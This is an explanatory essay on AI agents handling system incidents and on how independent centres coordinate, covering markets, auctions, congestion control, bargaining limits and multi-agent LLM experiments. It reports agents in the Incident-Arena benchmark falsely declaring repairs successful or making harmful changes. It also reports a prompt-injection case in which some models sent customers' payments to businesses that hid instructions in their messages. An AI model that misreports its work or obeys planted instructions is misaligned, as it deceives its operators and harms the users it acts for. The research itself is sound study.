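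| Agent and model | Problems from earlier benchmarks | New types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 per cent | 17.9 per cent |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 per cent | 28.2 per cent |
| Codex, with GPT-5.4 | 57.8 per cent | 15.4 per cent |

Only 13 problems were of the new types, so these figures are uncertain. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances to distract the agents, Claude Code's score on the new types rose to 48.7 per cent, which is hard to explain except by chance. The models tested are also no longer the latest.

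When a disk was returning intermittent errors, Stratus and Claude Code attributed the problem to the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. Agents also did badly on *metastable failures*, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone, as AWS's server-management program did. No agent identified both of the interacting causes.

But agents often repaired systems they had misdiagnosed. Their repairs worked in 68 to 89 per cent of cases when the diagnosis was right, and in 22 to 62 per cent when it was wrong. In some of the misdiagnosed cases, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy. In others, it saw that the failure hadn't gone away and tried something else.

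*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 repair tasks. An agent had an hour to fix a running application. It passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent hadn't damaged anything or exceeded its permissions. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time.

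Finding a useful action was rarely the main difficulty, as agents typically took their first correct one after 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, yet 41 per cent of those failed. Some agents declared success while the service was still unhealthy, and others went on to make a harmful change. More reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

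An agent can also get the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites results from the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, in which 76.0 per cent of agents named a correct service but only 61.5 per cent followed a verified path from the cause to the failure. A lucky guess is good enough if the repair is easy to test, but if confirming the repair takes 30,000 clean runs, the operator needs a better reason to believe the diagnosis.

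### From benchmarks to real incidents

Most of these benchmarks use deliberately planted faults, so they can only include faults that somebody thought of. OpenRCA uses failures recorded in business systems, but it gives the agent the correct half-hour of records to search. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) points out that other tests use frozen records or present one fault at a time. Its own test has overlapping faults in a system that keeps running. That is closer to the AWS outage, where each recovery put a new load on the next system while engineers were still working.

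Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they would be in practice. An engineer or AI system that had worked on the same network for years would know its peculiarities, but an agent in a test has usually never worked on it before. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) also warn, in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, that the method with the best overall score may not be the best one for a particular operator's system.

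Human database administrators made safe repairs in 93.4 per cent of scenarios on one benchmark that Fu and colleagues cite, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system. The gap may be much smaller for current models.

For now, people still step in when automated diagnosis fails. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) reports that AI agents at Microsoft investigate incidents in the company's services and propose repairs. When an agent fails, on-call engineers often read through what it did, change its instructions and run it again.

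Agents can also help turn new diagnoses into stored solutions. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which an agent assisted a team of eight on-call engineers. The engineers made the decisions, while the agent proposed updates to their *runbook*, the procedures a team follows when something breaks. Keeping a runbook current is normally a low priority for people dealing with live problems, so a machine that does it could prevent a lot of repeated thinking if the same faults recur.

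## Coordination among many independent centres

The engineers in that trial worked for one company, so they could agree on a runbook and follow it. If a fault begins in a neighbouring grid, its operator may have the records that would explain it and a reason to keep them private. That operator will also choose its own response, so a correct diagnosis may not be enough to fix the fault.

Independent centres would have to coordinate much more than repairs. They would need prices for exchanging power, ore or computing time. They would also need standards, such as a common frequency for alternating current, so that their equipment worked together. They would have to share things that none of them owned, such as a river or a band of radio frequencies, and they would need a way to settle disputes when one centre accused another of breaking an agreement.

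The number of relationships grows much faster than the number of centres. Among *n* centres there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs, which makes 499,500 for 1,000 centres. If every pair spent one day a year renegotiating its dealings, nearly 1,400 negotiations would be going on at any time. A common price or standard needs only 1,000 connections, one for each centre. Doubling the number of centres doubles the connections but roughly quadruples the pairs.

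The centres still have to settle on the same standard. Niu and Parsons (2009) note in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that a game may have several *equilibria*, sets of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own, and players can't tell which one the others will pick unless something else coordinates them. If two standards are equally good and nobody has built anything yet, a coin toss is enough. The choice is harder once centres own equipment, because those whose standard isn't chosen have to replace theirs. Japan's grid still runs at 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west because its early power companies bought generators from different countries.

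### Knowledge in many places

One authority could in principle set every price and standard, but the economist Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) why this would be hard. The relevant information about people's preferences and the available means starts out scattered among everyone in the economy. If somebody already had all of it, Hayek wrote, working out the best use of resources would be fairly simple. The dispute about planning is therefore about whether one central authority or many individuals should do it.

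Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know why. The price combines what miners and users know, and each manufacturer adds its own knowledge of where it can do without tin.

This supports the rarity view, since a factory controller could respond to the price of tin with a fixed rule. A large AI system might also be able to do the planner's job after all, since it could collect far more data than any ministry could in 1945. But some of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody looks for it, as when a manufacturer discovers a substitute for tin only because tin has become expensive. A centre may also underreport its stocks if it gains by doing so, however much data the planner can receive.

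### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much a market's rules can achieve when its traders do no thinking. They used a *continuous double auction*, the format of most stock exchanges. Buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as the highest bid meets the lowest asking price.

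Each market had six buyers and six sellers, and ran for six periods of 30 seconds. Buyers knew only what each unit was worth to them, and sellers knew only what it cost them. Gode and Sunder first used human traders, then replaced them with programs that named prices at random. One program could name any price within a wide range. The other used the same range, but never bid more than a unit was worth to the buyer or asked for less than it cost the seller.

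Gode and Sunder measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible. Averaged over five markets, people achieved 97.6 per cent, random traders with the no-loss rule 98.7 per cent, and random traders without it 78.3 per cent.

*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) uses a small example to show that avoiding losses doesn't explain the result on its own. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain is 15, which requires the three buyers with the highest values to trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. If every buyer instead traded with the seller whose cost was just below the buyer's value, nobody would lose, but the total gain would be only 5. The auction makes the better outcome more likely because buyers with high values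 tend to bid high, and the highest bid trades first.

Gode and Sunder concluded that most of the efficiency came from the structure of the auction, regardless of how intelligent the traders were. Later researchers found that this depended on the details of the auction's rules. After each trade, Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all outstanding offers, so the remaining traders drew new prices. *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) reports an average efficiency of 91 per cent in a simulation of a similar market with 200 random traders. When old offers stayed in place and each trader had only one chance to name a price, efficiency fell to about 50 per cent.

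According to *Time Matters* (2021), the computer scientist Dave Cliff showed that random traders match people only when supply and demand respond to price to a similar degree. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) points out that even where total gains were high, the random traders distributed them less well than people did.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat make the more basic objection that the no-loss rule belongs to the traders, not the market, because no exchange has information on what a good is worth to each buyer. They also show that prices in the random markets never settle. In a typical period, their standard deviation was 8.53, compared with 1.70 among human traders.

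These objections correct Gode and Sunder's explanation, but they don't show that a market needs advanced cognition. Less capable systems can easily check that they aren't trading at a loss. These systems include Cliff's slightly improved traders, which behaved like people in all the markets where he tested them, and traders using a simple learning rule of Gjerstad's, which had a standard deviation of 1.74.

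A larger gap is that the experimenters told each trader what every unit was worth. A grid operator buying a new kind of battery has to work out its value, and there may be no records to go by if the battery will stand somewhere unusually cold.

### Strangers on a shared line

The internet divides its capacity among strangers without prices. Under the classic form of *congestion control*, a computer sending data keeps raising its rate by a fixed amount. When a packet goes missing, which usually means that a line is full, the computer halves its rate.

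To see why this works, imagine two senders on a line that can carry 100 units, one of them sending 80 and the other 20. The line is full, so both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds 25 before the line is full again, and the process repeats:

| | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time the line is full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Second time | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Third time | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
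| Fourth time | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

When two senders increase their rates by the same amount, the gap between their rates stays the same, and when both halve their rates, the gap halves. They end up with nearly equal shares, although neither has direct information about the other.

People had to devise the rule. In October 1986, the speed of the connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were responding to lost packets by sending them again, which kept the lines overloaded. The computer scientists Van Jacobson and Michael Karels worked out the cause and published the rule as a remedy in 1988. Engineers have revised it several times since, but they don't have to think about each ordinary transfer of data.

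The rule also relies on cooperation. If one program opens nine connections and another opens only one, the first can get about nine-tenths of the line's capacity. Among centres with more at stake than download speeds, somebody would have to detect such tricks and decide how to respond.

### What the rules leave over

Auctions and congestion control are solutions that an economy can store and reuse billions of times. Advanced cognition is more likely to be needed to design such rules, bargain over one-off matters, and predict how others will adapt.

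Small details of a design can matter a great deal, as they did in LiCalzi and colleagues' simulation. But their method also shows how less capable systems can help with design. They ran many versions of the auction with random traders and compared the results. Cancelling all offers after each trade was unnecessary. Among versions that were about equally efficient, one did the most to ensure that individual traders got their fair share of the profit. It used a band of prices around the best offers to decide when traders should name new ones. The researchers had to decide what to vary and what to measure, but a simple program could do the rest. They had not tested the design on people, who might respond to it differently.

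Unique bargains offer fewer opportunities for such tests. If there is only one safe route for an undersea cable between two grids, and a third centre controls it, the route has no market price. The two sides could still reach an agreement through a simple procedure, such as each naming a figure and splitting the difference. A negotiator who understood both sides might find a much better deal, such as free use of the route in return for emergency power. Similarly, a contract can impose an automatic penalty for late delivery, but it may not cover a dispute over a cable that an underwater landslide has moved onto somebody else's seabed.

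Other centres may also respond to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. If a grid pays its neighbours for every reserve power station they keep ready, they might build the cheapest stations that qualify, and the grid could find out in the first cold winter that half of them won't start. The neighbours have a reason to look for such gaps in the rule.

The grid could close each gap as it appears, but once the neighbours have built their stations, they will resist any change that makes those stations worthless. So it is worth finding the gaps before the rule takes effect.

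### Bargains that fail anyway

Some negotiations fail for a reason that more intelligence can't remove. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for the simplest possible deal, in which one seller has an item that costs them *c* and one buyer values it at *v*. Each knows their own number but only the odds for the other's. The numbers are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then have all of these properties:

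- The item changes hands whenever *v* is greater than *c*.
- Neither side can expect to gain by acting as if their number were different.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

For example, suppose one grid can supply a block of power at a cost of 40, and its neighbour values that power at 70. If the buyer paid the cost the seller reported, and the seller received the value the buyer reported, both would do best to report truthfully, because neither could improve its own price by lying. But the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 70, so somebody else would have to supply the other 30.

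Without outside money, they could each name a price, trade if the buyer's is at least as high, and split the difference. Now both have a reason to exaggerate. If each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer bids

2v/3 + 8⅓

and the seller asks for

2c/3 + 25

If the buyer values the item at 70 and it costs the seller 40, the buyer bids 55 and the seller asks for about 51.7, so they trade. If the buyer's value is 60, the bid is only 48.3 and the deal fails, although it would have created a gain of 20. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The missed trades lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains on average, and in this example no other procedure without outside money can do better.

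The two grids would lose these deals even if superintelligent systems negotiated for them, as long as neither side could learn the other's number. Failed bargains therefore do not by themselves show that an economy needs cleverer negotiators.

Changing the circumstances can remove the limit. If the buyer's value is always above 60 and the seller's cost always below 50, a fixed price of 55 works every time. In a market with many buyers and sellers, nobody has much influence on the price, and the losses quickly become small. A government could pay a subsidy or compel the parties to trade. AI systems might also let each other inspect their records, so their values and costs would no longer be private.

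### Whether the centres stay separate

Centres that merged would have less reason to hide their costs from each other. To consider whether they would merge, Millidge uses an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from one another. Coase's idea is that a firm should buy a service from outside when dealing with an outsider costs less than organising the work internally.

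Better communication reduces both costs, so it could move the boundary in either direction. For example, a grid might buy weather forecasts because dealing with an outside forecaster costs 30 a year and managing its own would cost 40. If new technology reduces these costs to 15 and 10, the grid should take over the forecaster. Millidge points out that firms and states have grown much larger as communication has improved, and the economy hasn't broken up into tiny contractors.

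He thinks most of the cost of using outsiders comes from the two sides having to find each other, explain what they want and check what they get, rather than from making the deal. A company can move an employee to another project when plans change, whereas a contractor usually needs a well-defined task and a new contract. Research is an extreme case, because nobody can specify a prizewinning discovery in advance. Companies therefore mostly sell each other standard products.

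This suggests that the coordination requiring the most thought would tend to happen inside organisations, and that dealings between them would be simpler. Millidge doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and there are exceptions, such as the lawyers he mentions, whom companies hire from outside for open-ended advice.

If communication became good enough, the boundaries between AI minds might disappear. A merged grid would then have to allocate power among its own parts instead of negotiating over it with neighbours. Parts that shared a goal would have no reason to lie, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit would no longer apply. But Hayek's problem would remain wherever the parts held more information than they could send to one another, and the merged grid might even use internal prices to deal with it.

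Millidge gives several reasons why centres might stay separate, although he doubts some of them. One is distance, because signals take time to travel. Another is that some minds may want to be independent. He expects competition to work against this preference and thinks AI systems may find ways to merge their goals that each side can verify.

Diversity could also be self-sustaining. Each type of mind may have weaknesses, and the more common a type becomes, the more the others gain from exploiting its weaknesses. Ecologists use the same mechanism to explain why one species doesn't always displace the rest. Millidge has become less convinced that it would apply to very advanced minds, which could probably fix any obvious weakness. But he admits that humans still have exploitable weaknesses despite being far more capable than the first worms.

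### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how well groups of AI agents coordinate. Better rules have produced the clearest improvements so far, although stronger models have been harder to cheat.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of language-model agents working in teams built with seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed at 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework. A little over two-fifths of the problems came from flaws in the system's design, such as badly defined roles. About a third were misunderstandings between agents, and the rest were failures to check the work properly.

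One of the frameworks, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. A change to its workflow raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that adding a check on the overall objective raised it by 15.6 points. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent all the failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion in support of having several agents do the same step and compare answers, though this helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. The failure rates are probably out of date, since the models were from 2024 and 2025.

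Coordination rules can also cause failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked together to estimate probabilities. In one case, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority gave way. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

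Adding agents helps with some tasks and hurts with others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that talked to each other directly, and a mixture of the last two. It tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from three developers.

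On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. Teams tended to add little, or do harm, once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models may therefore reduce the need for teams, at least where one agent can have all the information.

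These were mostly teams with a single goal and one operator, so they provide little evidence about independent centres. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Some of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur in this setting. New failures appear, such as an agent never finding out that another has a useful ability, or choosing a partner because of how its description is worded.

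Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, is closer to an economy of independent centres. In this simulated market, AI agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, compared their offers and paid for one. The best models got close to the ideal result for customers when search was perfect, but did worse in more realistic conditions. Showing an agent more businesses didn't help, since most models still contacted only a few.

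Agents also tended to accept the first reasonable offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable than a better offer. A *clearing house*, which Niu and Parsons describe, might fix this. An auctioneer collects all the offers before any trades take place, so a fast reply brings no advantage.

Stronger models made more difference when businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, but some other models, including GPT-4o, sent all of the customers' payments to businesses that hid instructions in their messages.

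In a market with simpler rules, the strongest models did worse than a smaller one. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a famous 1962 auction experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had private values or costs from 75 cents to 3.25 dollars. In theory, six trades should take place in each round, at 2 dollars. Each model played five rounds, and the researchers ran the whole experiment ten times. The price spread in the table is the typical distance of prices from 2 dollars, as a percentage of 2 dollars:

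| Traders | Efficiency, first round | Efficiency, last round | Price spread, first round | Price spread, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79 per cent | 91 per cent | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 per cent | 72 per cent | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 per cent | 67 per cent | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| People, in 1962 | Not given | Not given | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to measure the effect of model size. Gode and Sunder's random traders also came closer to full efficiency than any of these models, but they traded in different markets and drew new prices after each trade.

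GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents bargained too hard. They usually improved an offer by only one cent and waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, so many rounds ended before they could trade. Closing a one-dollar gap a cent at a time takes about 100 offers. At that pace, six trades would take about 600 offers, but a round allowed only 300. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers were just as slow, but nearly 40 per cent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents.

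Allowing more time might have produced more trades. The exchange could also have required each new offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents, which would have closed a one-dollar gap in about ten offers. Struski and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but doing so would be an easy way to find out whether the models needed more ability or only a market better suited to the way they trade.
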